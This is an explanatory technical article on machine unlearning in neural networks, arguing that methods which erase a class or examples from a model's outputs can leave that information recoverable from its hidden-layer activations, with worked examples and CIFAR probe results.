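# Machine unlearning in a neural network's activations

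## Training influence, weights and activations

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some of the training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 for systems that could forget chosen data quickly and completely. The direct method is to train a new model without the data. For a large neural network, this takes too much computation to repeat for every removal request, so most research concerns ways to alter the existing model. It is fairly easy to check that an altered network's outputs no longer show the data. Checking the rest of the network is harder, because the data can still affect its activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output, even when the output shows no sign of the data.

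Some of the demand for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, also points to copyright disputes over training data, such as the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers also want to undo the damage from mislabelled, outdated or deliberately poisoned examples. In language models, they also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

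### From weights to activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer holds a table of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights; afterwards they stay fixed. When an input x arrives (the pixel values of a photograph, say), the first layer multiplies it by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number by zero. The resulting list of numbers is that layer's activations, also called its representation or hidden state, and it serves as the input to the next layer. With h₀(x) = x, layer l computes

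hₗ(x) = σ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁(x) + bₗ),

where Wₗ is the table of weights, bₗ the constants and σ the nonlinear function. Image networks and language models arrange the multiplications in more elaborate ways, but the order of events is the same. The last layer or layers, the readout, turn the final activations into an output: one score per class in an image classifier, one score per possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. Writing h for everything before the readout and g for the readout itself, the whole model is

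f(x) = g(h(x)).

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers in which g is a single linear map, so the score for a class is the inner product of h(x) with that class's weight vector, plus a constant. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) splits the network at the same place and calls the two parts the encoder and the head.

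Training changes only the weights. The network computes activations when it processes an input and discards them afterwards, so they don't store training photographs as a file would. A training example can affect the activations only through the weights it helped to set.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data and A(D) the resulting weights. The influence of a training example z on layer l, for an input x, is the difference in activations hₗ(x; A(D)) − hₗ(x; A(D∖z)), where D∖z is the training data without z. This is a special case of the definition in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), where the influence of z is m(A(D)) − m(A(D∖z)) for any measurement m of a trained model. Usually m is the loss on a test example, but it can also be a vector, such as a layer's activations for x. The input x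 can be z itself or any other input.

However, training is random because the starting weights and the order of the data differ from run to run, so A(D) is a draw from a distribution of models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of m over many runs that include z with its distribution over many runs that exclude it. The result depends on how the distributions are compared. In a small regression task, they found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

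Activations are harder to compare between training runs than outputs, because two runs can hold nearly the same information along different axes. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained small language models that differed only in their random seed and compared their activations number by number. The median cosine similarity was practically zero (between −0.0004 and +0.0042). Yet the models' centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their activations, was between 0.88 and 0.99. Subtracting one run's activations from another's would mostly measure the rotation of the axes. A sound comparison needs either the same seed in both runs or a measure that rotation leaves unchanged, such as CKA.

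Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an example's influence has no definite value until we specify the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the example, and the training that follows the change. Using a simple classifier for which they could compute exact answers, they found that leaving an example out and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the most influential examples. So a claim that some data's influence is gone is incomplete without these three details. Here, the behaviour is a layer's activations, the change is removal, and the training that follows is a complete rerun.

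The same comparison works for a set of examples. The forget set is the training data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the rest. The original model is trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set only, and is the usual standard for judging unlearning. The unlearned model is what an unlearning method produces from the original model. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) also states the goal for hidden layers, pairing the original model's activations with the retrained model's.

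This definition excludes whatever a network computes from the input itself. If an image classifier is shown a photograph of a dog that was never in its training data, its activations will still describe a dog, because it learned to pick out ears and fur from other photographs. Most of what the activations contain about a photograph that *was* in the training data would likewise have been there without training on it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) write in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that removing the influence of given examples means removing only the additional knowledge that exists because the model was trained on them. A lot of what the model can do with those examples may remain. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) retrained an image classifier without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The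 retrained model labelled about 95% of the omitted images correctly, close to its 94% on ordinary test images.

### One example, a class, a body of knowledge

Unlearning has at least three kinds of target. The first is one or more individually chosen examples, such as a person's photograph or medical record. The second is a whole class, such as every image labeled "airplane". The third is a fact or body of knowledge, such as the plot of a novel or the methods of growing a pathogen, which is spread over many documents in many wordings.

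Triantafillou and colleagues think that using the word "unlearning" for different goals has confused the field. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing the concept behind them, including its unlisted instances. Suppose a forget set holds two circles and a star, and the retain set has many more circles but few stars. A model retrained without those three items still classifies the circles correctly but misclassifies the star. Removing the concept "circle or star" requires a different reference, a model trained without any circles or stars.

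Class forgetting is popular with experimenters partly because the two aims coincide. The labels identify every instance of the class, so the forget set and the concept are the same thing. For knowledge in a language model, the two aims differ greatly. Nobody can list every passage that bears on a subject, researchers often have no access to the training data, and the texts in the forget set may not come from that data.

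A single example usually leaves a much smaller trace than a class because other examples teach the same things. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured this for labels. They defined an example's memorization score as the probability that a model trained with it predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. To estimate the score, they trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and compared the models trained with and without each example. Clearly typical images scored near 0, while those that scored near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. High scores were not rare, since about 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scored 0.3 or more.

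*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that in image generators, the influence of individual data sources begins to vanish as the training set grows. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that near-duplicates sharply reduce an example's influence on itself, since removing one copy changes little when another remains. Yet the text of such examples was still nearly extractable from a small language model, so a tiny influence for one copy does not show that the content is absent.

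Direct measurements of a single example's influence are scarce, because each one takes two full training runs. Speck and Shepard made 24 of them, with language models of 124 million weights. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch with a row that contained a short passage, and they compared each resulting model with a twin that had the same seed and no replacement. Fifty steps later, models that had received either of the two prose passages tested predicted that passage measurably better than models that had received a different one. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage. For one of the two passages, the final test was too weak to have detected even the initial effect, so the evidence of fading rests mainly on the other. The activations still differed from the twin's, with CKA between 0.937 and 0.997 depending on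 the layer, but a passage of random characters moved them about as far as fluent prose did. The example had therefore changed the activations without leaving a detectable trace of its content in them. These results cover a single early exposure in a small model, and a text that recurs or appears late in training could well have a different effect.

One class of CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the data, as much as the random tenth removed in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. Yet when Gao and colleagues retrained a model without one class, it labelled none of that class's images correctly. This is partly because a readout trained without examples of a label never learns to choose it. But the network also has no examples from which to learn activations that distinguish the class, whereas removing a random tenth leaves thousands of similar examples. Results on classes therefore do not necessarily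 apply to single examples.

When single examples do have a measurable effect on a network, the effect seems to lie mostly before the last layer. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes), froze its final activations, and then refitted only the last layer on thousands of random subsets. If memorization happened in the last layer, it should have appeared in the refitted models. They found 38 examples with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network on each subset. The frozen activations of the memorized examples were already close to those of others in their class, so fitting the last layer required little further memorization.

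### Common methods

Most unlearning methods in use are approximate. They adjust the original model without proof that the result matches a retrained one. Fan and colleagues, who introduced SalUn, describe several of these methods for images. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced NegGrad+ and SCRUB. Ren and colleagues cover the methods for language models.

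- Retain-set fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set alone and relies on the rest to fade.
- Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, moving the weights so that the loss there goes up.
- NegGrad+ does the same while also training normally on the retain set.
- Random labelling fine-tunes the model on the forget set with wrong labels drawn at random.
- SalUn combines random labels with normal training on the retain set, and changes only the weights to which the forget-set loss is most sensitive, typically half of them.
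- SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's output probabilities on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO), for language models, lowers the probability of the forget-set text with a loss that flattens out as the probability falls, so that the model deteriorates much more slowly than under plain gradient ascent.

Each of these losses is a function of the network's output. Training on them may also change h(x), but none of them contains a term that requires h(x) to change.

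### Testing the outputs, and probing behind them

The usual tests also measure outputs. *Erase at the Core* (2026) lists forget accuracy, retain accuracy and membership inference as the standard set. Forget accuracy is the share of correct answers on the forget set or, in class forgetting, often on test images of the forgotten class. Some papers report one minus this figure and call it unlearning accuracy. Retain accuracy is the same share for the data to keep, and it drops if a method simply wrecks the model.

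The target accuracy on the forget set depends on the reason for unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues want it as low as possible when the forget set's labels were harmful or biased. For privacy, they want it to match the accuracy of a model retrained without the forget set, because an unusually large error on an example can reveal that it was deleted.

Membership inference tests whether an unlearned model's forget-set examples can be distinguished from examples it never trained on. In the basic version, an attacker trains a small classifier to separate the two groups by the model's losses, then tests it on fresh losses from both. An accuracy of 50% means that the attacker cannot distinguish them. In one experiment, Kurmanji and colleagues had a CIFAR-10 classifier forget 100 images of a single class. The attack was right 65% of the time on the original model and 54% on the retrained one. After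 SCRUB it was right 78% of the time, so the method had made the deleted images easier to identify than they were in the original model. Using an earlier checkpoint, where the error on the forget set was less extreme, lowered the attack's accuracy to 59%. The test is best suited to single examples. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that when the target is a body of knowledge, an attacker may find no trace of the listed texts even though the model still has the knowledge from other texts.

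All three tests examine only g(h(x)). To examine h(x), researchers use a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. They run labelled inputs through the network, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple classifier to them while keeping the network's weights fixed. Gao and colleagues fit a linear probe to the final activations. Jeon and colleagues replace each network's head with a randomly initialized one and train the new head on 2% of the data. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form a small model can use, but not how the information got there. Since activations describe any input to some degree, including inputs from outside the training data, a probe's score on an unlearned model means little unless it is compared with the score of the same kind of probe on a retrained model.

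## Why outputs can forget while activations do not

Training data can affect a network's activations only through its weights. Whether removing the data from the weights also removes it from the activations therefore depends on what "removed from the weights" means, and researchers use such phrases for three different things.

### Three meanings of removal

The strictest meaning of unlearning is equivalence to retraining, which is how Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning. Let Train(R) be the random outcome of training on the retain set R, and let Θ′ be the weights that an unlearning procedure returns. The procedure is exact if Θ′ has the same probability distribution as Train(R) for any training data and any deletion request. The definition compares distributions because training is random.

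In a looser sense, "unlearning" means that a developer changed the weights until the outputs looked right, as with gradient ascent and NPO. Yoon and colleagues call this suppression. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for results equivalent to retraining without the data, which Triantafillou and colleagues would call "untraining".

In the loosest sense, a network has forgotten when its weights have moved a long way from the original model's. Distance alone is weak evidence of forgetting. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, point out that a deep network has a large "null space" of different weights that give the same outputs on all test inputs. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, changes the table of weights but not what the network computes. Its activations are the same numbers in a different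 order.

Even when unlearning changes the activations a great deal, it can leave them less like a retrained model's than they were at the start. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) had a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one class and compared its activations on that class with those of ten retrained models. The average similarity (CKA) to these models was 0.58 for the original model and 0.80 for another retrained model. An unlearning method called Amnesiac reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the resulting model's CKA with the retrained models was only 0.09.

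Of the three, only equivalence to retraining extends to the activations. For a given input, a layer's activations are a fixed function of the weights, so if the unlearned and retrained weights have the same distribution, the activations do too. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto built this into their definition of forgetting in an earlier paper, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019). They require that no function an attacker applies to the weights, including one that computes a layer's activations, yield information about the forget set beyond what the retain set already reveals.

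Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so Yoon and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which the two distributions need only be close. Under their definition, researchers can compare either the models' weights or their behaviour, such as the text they generate from a set of prompts. A guarantee about behaviour does not cover activations, and a guarantee about weights covers them only if it includes the weights that produce them. If a developer retrains only the last layer on the retain set, that layer no longer depends directly on the forget set, but the activations it receives are identical to the original model's.

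### The argument in steps

For the two looser meanings, the inference from outputs to activations fails. The argument has four premises:

1. The output is g(h(x)), so it depends both on the weights that compute the activations h(x) and on the weights of the readout g.
2. Different activations can give the same output, because g discards information.
3. The losses that most unlearning methods minimise, and the standard tests of their success, depend only on the output.
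4. A loss or test that depends only on the output cannot distinguish between two networks with the same outputs and different activations.

It follows that a method can reach its training objective and pass the tests while the forget set's influence remains in h(x).

The second premise holds more strongly for some networks than for others. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 activations in its last hidden layer, and for CIFAR-10 its readout turns them into 10 class scores. A linear map from 512 numbers to 10 must send at least 502 independent directions to zero. These directions make up the map's kernel, and moving the activations along them doesn't change the scores. Language models usually have more token scores than final activations. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 token scores and 4,096 final activations, and a linear map into a larger space need not send any direction to zero. Someone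 who saw every score could in principle work back to the final activations. But users often see only the token that the model samples, and information in earlier layers can still be lost before the last one.

The conclusion is also only about what can happen. Training on outputs can change h, g or both, and the argument does not determine which. For class forgetting, Gao and colleagues found that methods mainly suppress the classifier early on and leave the forgotten class's features largely intact.

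### Models with the same outputs and different activations

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score based on outputs can establish that the activations have lost the data. Take the original model f, with final activations h_f(x), and any other model g, with activations h_g(x), readout weights V and constants b. The most interesting choice for g is the retrained model. Now build a new model by placing the two hidden layers side by side, and join the original's half to every output with a weight of zero:

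[V, 0] · [h_g(x); h_f(x)] + b = V h_g(x) + b = g(x).

The combined model gives the retrained model's output on every input. The two models therefore get the same results on forget accuracy, retain accuracy, any membership attack that works by querying the model, and any measure of distance from the retrained model's outputs. Yet the combined model's hidden layer contains a full copy of the original model's activations. If a linear probe can read something from h_f, a linear probe on the combined layer can read it too, by giving the other half a weight of zero.

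The proof assumes that the developer can widen the hidden layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that without this freedom the outputs can sometimes be enough. Suppose a model is a linear readout on d features that are known and fixed in advance. Its outputs on d linearly independent inputs then determine all the readout's weights, so the weights can't hold information that those outputs don't reveal. This exception doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, which learn their features from the data.

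A cruder version needs no extra units. It deletes the forgotten class's output unit, or equivalently sets that unit's weights to zero and its constant to an enormous negative number (Bhattacharjee and colleagues used −10⁹). The classifier can never choose the class, so its forget accuracy is zero. Its retain accuracy can only rise, because removing a losing score does not change the winner, and some images wrongly assigned to the deleted class will now get the right label. The hidden layers do not change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that this trick passes every output test, which seems too strong. It passes tests of accuracy, but the other class scores on the forgotten images still come from the original model, and comparing them with a retrained model's scores could reveal the difference. The side-by-side model passes both kinds of test.

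The construction by Yong and colleagues also keeps the hidden layer at its usual width. They start from a retrained model with a linear readout W and choose a nonzero vector z₀ in its kernel, so that Wz₀ = 0. They then define the unlearned model's activations as

h_u(x) = h_r(x) + z₀ if x is in the forget set, and h_u(x) = h_r(x) if x is in the retain set,

where h_r(x) is the retrained model's activation vector. The outputs agree on all the training data, since W(h_r(x) + z₀) = W h_r(x). But the activations differ on the forget set, and a linear function of them that gives some weight to z₀ can detect the shift.

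The theorem proves less than the side-by-side model does. The outputs agree on the training data, but the theorem doesn't cover other inputs. The difference in activations is a new signal that marks only whether an input belongs to the forget set, not a remnant of what the original model learned. Yong and colleagues call the theorem "modest" and use it only to justify looking beyond the outputs. Experiments are needed to find out how often real methods produce such models, because neither construction shows this.

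### A secret that softmax cancels

Language models offer another way to hide information, because their readout ends with a function called softmax. The readout first computes a score, or logit, Vᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

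Consider a model with two hidden units and three output tokens. The first unit, h₁, equals 1 whatever the secret is. The second, h₂, is +1 or −1 according to the secret (whether a certain person has diabetes, say), and the two values are equally likely. The logits are

V₁ = h₁ + 2h₂, V₂ = 2h₂, V₃ = −h₁ + 2h₂.

The second unit has the same weight, 2, for all three tokens. The results are as follows.

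| Secret | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Logits | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, +1) | (3, 2, 1) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −2, −3) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Here the sampled token holds 0 bits of information about the secret, since its probabilities are the same in both cases. The activations hold 1 bit, because the sign of h₂ shows which of the two equally likely cases is true. The raw logits would also reveal the secret, so the example depends on the model's operator releasing only tokens or probabilities.

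In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) try to turn this idea into a general theorem. They call a direction v in the activations ε-insensitive if moving one unit along it adds nearly the same amount to every logit, meaning that every entry of Wv is within ε of a single number λ. In the example, v is the direction of h₂, Wv = (2, 2, 2), and ε = 0.

Let C be the context (the prompt and the text so far), R the final activations, Z the next token and S the secret. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the activations into parts:

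R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ.

Here r₀ is the average activation vector, μ_S is the average position along v for a given value of the secret, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. They assume that ζ and ξ are independent of the context and the secret, and that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ². They then derive two bounds on mutual information, I:

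I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

N is the entropy power, a measure of how widely a continuous quantity spreads. The first bound is supposed to show that the activations hold a certain amount of information about the secret, and the second that the output holds very little. Since ε depends on the readout and N(μ_S) depends on the layers before it, Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the output can hold no information about the secret while the activations hold any amount.

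The theorem doesn't establish this, because its lower bound is zero whenever μ_S takes only finitely many values. The entropy power is then zero, so the bound becomes ½ log 1 = 0. In the example above, if we add a little normally distributed noise to h₂, as the theorem requires, the activations still hold almost exactly 1 bit, but the lower bound is 0. Larger examples have the same problem, because Reisizadeh and colleagues define S as a function of the correct response, which is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. There are only finitely many responses of any limited length, so μ_S can take only finitely many values.

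The upper bound is true but uninformative. It limits how much the output Z reveals about the secret S to someone who already has the context C. In the model that Reisizadeh and colleagues describe, the context fixes R, and the token then depends only on random sampling. I(S; Z | C) is therefore zero for every such model, even an original model that outputs the secret whenever a user asks for it. By the same reasoning, I(S; R | C) is zero. The theorem's apparent gap comes from conditioning on the context in only one of the two bounds.

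The theorem also assumes that ζ is independent of the context and the secret, and normally distributed with positive variance. This cannot hold if the context fixes R, because the context and the secret then determine ζ. A quantity they determine can be independent of them only if it is constant, and a constant has zero variance. The theorem would need another source of noise in the hidden layer, which the model as described does not have.

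Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that if no logit changes by more than δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new softmax distributions over tokens is at most δ²/2. This divergence measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples. Moving an activation vector a distance t along an ε-insensitive direction changes each logit by at most εt, so the divergence between the outputs is at most ε²t²/2. This bound requires no assumption about noise and holds however many values the secret can take.

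With this lemma, the example no longer depends on perfect cancellation. Suppose the three weights on h₂ differ slightly, so that ε = 0.01. The distance between the two activation vectors is 2, so the divergence is at most 0.0002, and a single token reveals almost nothing, although the activations still hold the full bit. But the divergences add up over independent samples. After ten thousand tokens sampled from the same context, the upper bound is 2, and a divergence that large would be enough to distinguish the two cases fairly well.

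The example therefore proves that a readout can hide what the activations contain, with both quantities measured in the same way. It is less clear how closely a large language model would resemble the example. For perfect cancellation in Llama 2 7B, a direction in 4,096 dimensions would have to affect all 32,000 logits equally, which is unlikely unless training happens to favour it. The secret would also have to be absent from every direction the readout responds to.

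### Are equal outputs enough?

Golatkar and colleagues make a good case for judging some models only by their outputs. An attacker who can only query a model sees its outputs, which cannot contain more information about the forget set than the weights do. For a limited number of queries, their bounds on what such an attacker can learn are orders of magnitude smaller than their bounds for an attacker who has the weights. Requiring the weights to match may then be needlessly strict, since much of the difference may lie in the null space. Golatkar and colleagues still don't regard hiding a class's output as proper forgetting, because the information remains in the model.

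The case for judging unlearning by a model's outputs is strongest when the model never changes. In practice, developers fine-tune models, adapt them to new tasks and process further deletion requests. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that a single step of such training can make two models with matching outputs behave differently.

They compare a retrained and an unlearned model, each with a linear readout, that give the same outputs on N inputs x₁, …, x_N. Take one labelled input xᵢ and update only the readout by one step of gradient descent with step size η. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which is the same for both models because their outputs are the same. If φ(x) is a model's final activation vector, the step changes its output on another input xⱼ by

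−η gᵢ (φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ)).

The inner product φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) controls how far training on one input affects the output on another. If it differs between the two models, their outputs on xⱼ will no longer agree. The table of all these inner products, with entry K_ij = φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ), is the model's Gram matrix K. Squaring the gaps and adding them up over all the inputs gives Dolgova and colleagues' formula:

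Σᵢ ‖F⁺_retr,i − F⁺_unl,i‖² / (η² ‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K_retr − K_unl‖².

F⁺_retr,i and F⁺_unl,i are the two models' outputs on all N inputs after the step on xᵢ, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The sum on the left runs over N separate experiments, each of which takes one step from the two original readouts. If the outputs agree after each of these steps, the Gram matrices must be identical, so the two sets of activations are the same up to a rotation.

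A variant of the earlier example makes the formula concrete. Let x₁ and x₂ be inputs with secrets +1 and −1. The retrained model has activations (1, 0) for both, and the unlearned model has (1, 1) and (1, −1). Give the second unit a weight of zero in both readouts, so that the logits agree exactly. Now take a step on x₁. In the retrained model, the outputs on both inputs change by −ηg₁. In the unlearned model, the output on x₁ changes by −2ηg₁ and the output on x₂ does not change at all. One step has exposed the secret that the readout was hiding. The squared gaps, divided by η²‖g₁‖², add up to 2. A step on x₂ gives another 2, and the total of 4 is the squared difference between the Gram matrices

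K_retr = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and K_unl = [[2, 0], [0, 2]].

The formula also shows that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' side-by-side model is fragile. Its Gram matrix is the sum of the retrained model's and the original's, so the difference on the right-hand side is the original model's Gram matrix. The zero weights that kept the old activations out of the output generally become nonzero at the first training step.

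Yong and colleagues' construction is similarly unstable. Dolgova and colleagues consider differences in activations that are invisible to a given readout, such as a shift by z₀. These differences remain invisible after a step on an input only if they are at right angles to that input's activations. If they remain invisible after separate steps on enough inputs for the activations to span the whole space, they must be zero.

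Dolgova and colleagues also give a version that centres the activations by subtracting each model's average activation vector. The difference between the centred Gram matrices is never larger than the difference between the full ones, so it gives a lower limit on the gap. It doesn't give an upper limit, because if one model's activations equal the other's plus a constant vector, the centred matrices are identical but the outputs can still separate. CKA compares the same centred matrices after rescaling them, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that two models will respond alike to further training.

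The size of the gap depends on the step size and the gradient, and it may be negligible if the model already fits the new example well. The gap is likely to matter most when someone trains the model on the forget set again, because an unlearned model usually does badly on that data, which makes the gradients large. The formula doesn't determine the direction of the gap. The unlearned model may recover the forgotten data faster than a retrained model would, or it may do worse at something unrelated because unlearning damaged its activations.

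Dolgova and colleagues observed the second kind of gap when they replaced the readout. They used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 from a small image model, and most of the methods did well on the standard tests. They then froze the activations and trained a new linear readout to recognise species of flowers. The new readout was right 90.3% of the time with the retrained model's activations and 89.7% with the original's. One unlearning method, which had barely changed the original's activations, also reached 89.7%. The other seven reached between 75.5% and 85.6%, and accuracy tended to be lower where more of the retrained model's features were missing.

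## What remains in image classifiers, and how it is measured

To test whether real unlearning methods suppress data at the outputs but leave it in the activations, researchers have mostly studied image classifiers that must forget a whole class. Class labels make it easy to check whether the activations still separate that class from the others.

### How a readout turns away from a class

When training continues until a classifier makes almost no errors on its training data, the final activations settle into a regular pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Gao and colleagues use it to explain how a class can vanish from the outputs. Let μ_k be the average of the final activations over the training images of class k, measured from the average of all the class means, and let w_k be the readout's weight vector for that class. Neural collapse has four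 properties:

- The activations of all the images in a class gather at the class mean.
- The K class means have equal lengths and lie as far apart as possible, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K−1).
- Each readout vector w_k points in the same direction as its class mean μ_k.
- The network's answer is always the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

With three classes, the means are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each arrow has length 1 and each readout vector equals its class mean, an image of class 1 gets the scores (1, −½, −½) and an image of class 2 gets (−½, 1, −½). Reversing only the first readout vector, so that w₁ = −μ₁, changes these scores to (−1, −½, −½) and (½, 1, −½). The network no longer classifies the first image as class 1 but still labels the second correctly, although all its activations are the same as before.

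Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent leads to such a reversal under two assumptions: the original model has collapsed completely, and the class means do not move during unlearning. Their loss is the usual classification loss on the retained classes, minus the same loss on the forgotten class k, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² on large readout weights. Without the penalty, the loss on class k could grow forever and there would be no minimum. Setting the gradient for w_k to zero gives

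λ w_k = −(1 − p − q/(K−1)) μ_k.

Here p is the probability the model assigns to class k on images of class k, and q is the probability it assigns to class k on images of any other class. Once the model has forgotten class k, p is small and the bracket is positive, so w_k points directly away from μ_k. The readout vector of each retained class i becomes αμᵢ + βμ_k, where α and β are positive. This tilts the vector towards μ_k, the mean of the forgotten class, and the model spreads that class's images across the retained classes.

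The proof covers accuracy only on the forgotten class. With this particular loss, the retained classes would not keep theirs. A retained image gets the right label only if α is greater than β, and the same equations give

α − β = (p − r) / (λ(K−1)),

where r is the probability of the correct label on a retained image. The readout would have to be surer of the forgotten class on its own images than of the retained classes on theirs. More weight on the retained classes solves the problem. If their part of the loss has weight ρ, the numerator becomes ρ(1 − r) − (1 − p), which can stay positive with r close to 1 when ρ is large.

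The theorem is therefore idealised, and the main evidence for it comes from measurements on real networks. Gao and colleagues rescaled each class's readout vector and class mean to length 1 and measured the distance between them. After unlearning, this distance grew considerably for the forgotten class, while the readout vectors and class means of the retained classes stayed largely aligned.

### Changing only the readout

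If turning the readout vector is enough, unlearning methods should work about as well when they can change only the readout. Gao and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 models by applying each method to the whole network and to the readout alone. NegGrad+, random labelling, SalUn and SCRUB all reduced accuracy on one forgotten class of CIFAR-10 to 0% in both versions. The readout-only versions did slightly better on the other nine classes, with 93.1% to 93.4% accuracy against 91.4% to 93.2% for the full versions. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set showed the largest difference, leaving 47.7% accuracy on the forgotten class when applied to all the layers and 0% when applied only to the readout.

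The results matched less closely on CIFAR-100. With one class forgotten, readout-only SCRUB labelled 5.0% of that class's images correctly, compared with 0.2% for full SCRUB. But every readout-only run left the original model's activations unchanged.

Jeon and colleagues built a deliberately superficial method, head distillation, to see how well it would score on the usual tests. It freezes everything before the readout. For each training image, it takes the original model's class scores, replaces the forgotten class's score with minus infinity, and converts the results into probabilities. It then trains the readout to match these probabilities. This is close to deleting the class's output unit, but the unit stays in place and training pushes its probability toward zero.

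On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, head distillation took 6.2 seconds. Jeon and colleagues compared it with five other methods, which took about 30 to 60 times as long. All six methods reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class. Head distillation's test accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained model's, and its output probabilities were the second closest to that model's.

Head distillation also came first on membership inference. Here, an attacker learns to distinguish retain-set images from test images by how uncertain the model's outputs are. The attacker then classifies the forget set, and the score is the share of those images it labels as training data. An unlearned model should match the retrained model's score, which was 10.6%. Head distillation scored 2.1%, which was the closest of the six methods but still far off. Jeon and colleagues also tested a longer list of methods,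 and some came closer, including one that fine-tunes only the last ten layers on the retain set and scored 11.6%. Head distillation could therefore still fail a strict comparison with a retrained model. But it would rank at or near the top of the six methods on these tests, even though it removes nothing from the activations.

### What a new readout can recover

A linear probe replaces the network's misaligned readout with a newly trained one. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on all the training images, including correctly labeled images of the forgotten class, and measured its accuracy on test images. They also used a simpler classifier that computes the mean activations of each class and assigns each test image to the class with the nearest mean. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class of CIFAR-10, averaged over ten experiments that each removed a different class.

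| Model | Its own readout | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |

Random labelling and SalUn left the forgotten class almost as easy to separate as in the original model. Gao and colleagues tracked one random-labelling run in which airplanes were the forgotten class. The network's accuracy on airplanes dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout the run.

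NegGrad+ fits the explanation less well. Its loss is the closest to the one in the theorem, but the theorem assumes that the class means stay fixed, and NegGrad+ changed the activations more than any other method in the table. The assumption is much closer to the truth for random labelling and SalUn, and Gao and colleagues state that a similar argument applies to random labelling.

The probe itself trains on thousands of labelled images of the forgotten class, so these scores do not directly measure memory. It reached 77.4% even on the activations of a model retrained without that class. At most about 15 points of SalUn's score can therefore be due to the original model's training on the class. SCRUB and NegGrad+ scored below the retrained model, so the probe provides no evidence that traces of the class remain after either method.

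A readout trained on less data relies more on distinctions that are already easy to draw from the activations. Jeon and colleagues trained new readouts on a random 2% of CIFAR-10 (1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class). With the retrained model's activations, the readout labelled at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images correctly. With activations from SalUn, random labelling and Bad-T, a method that trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher, it labelled more than 82% correctly. The gap from retraining was more than 40 points, compared with 15 when the readouts were trained on all the data.

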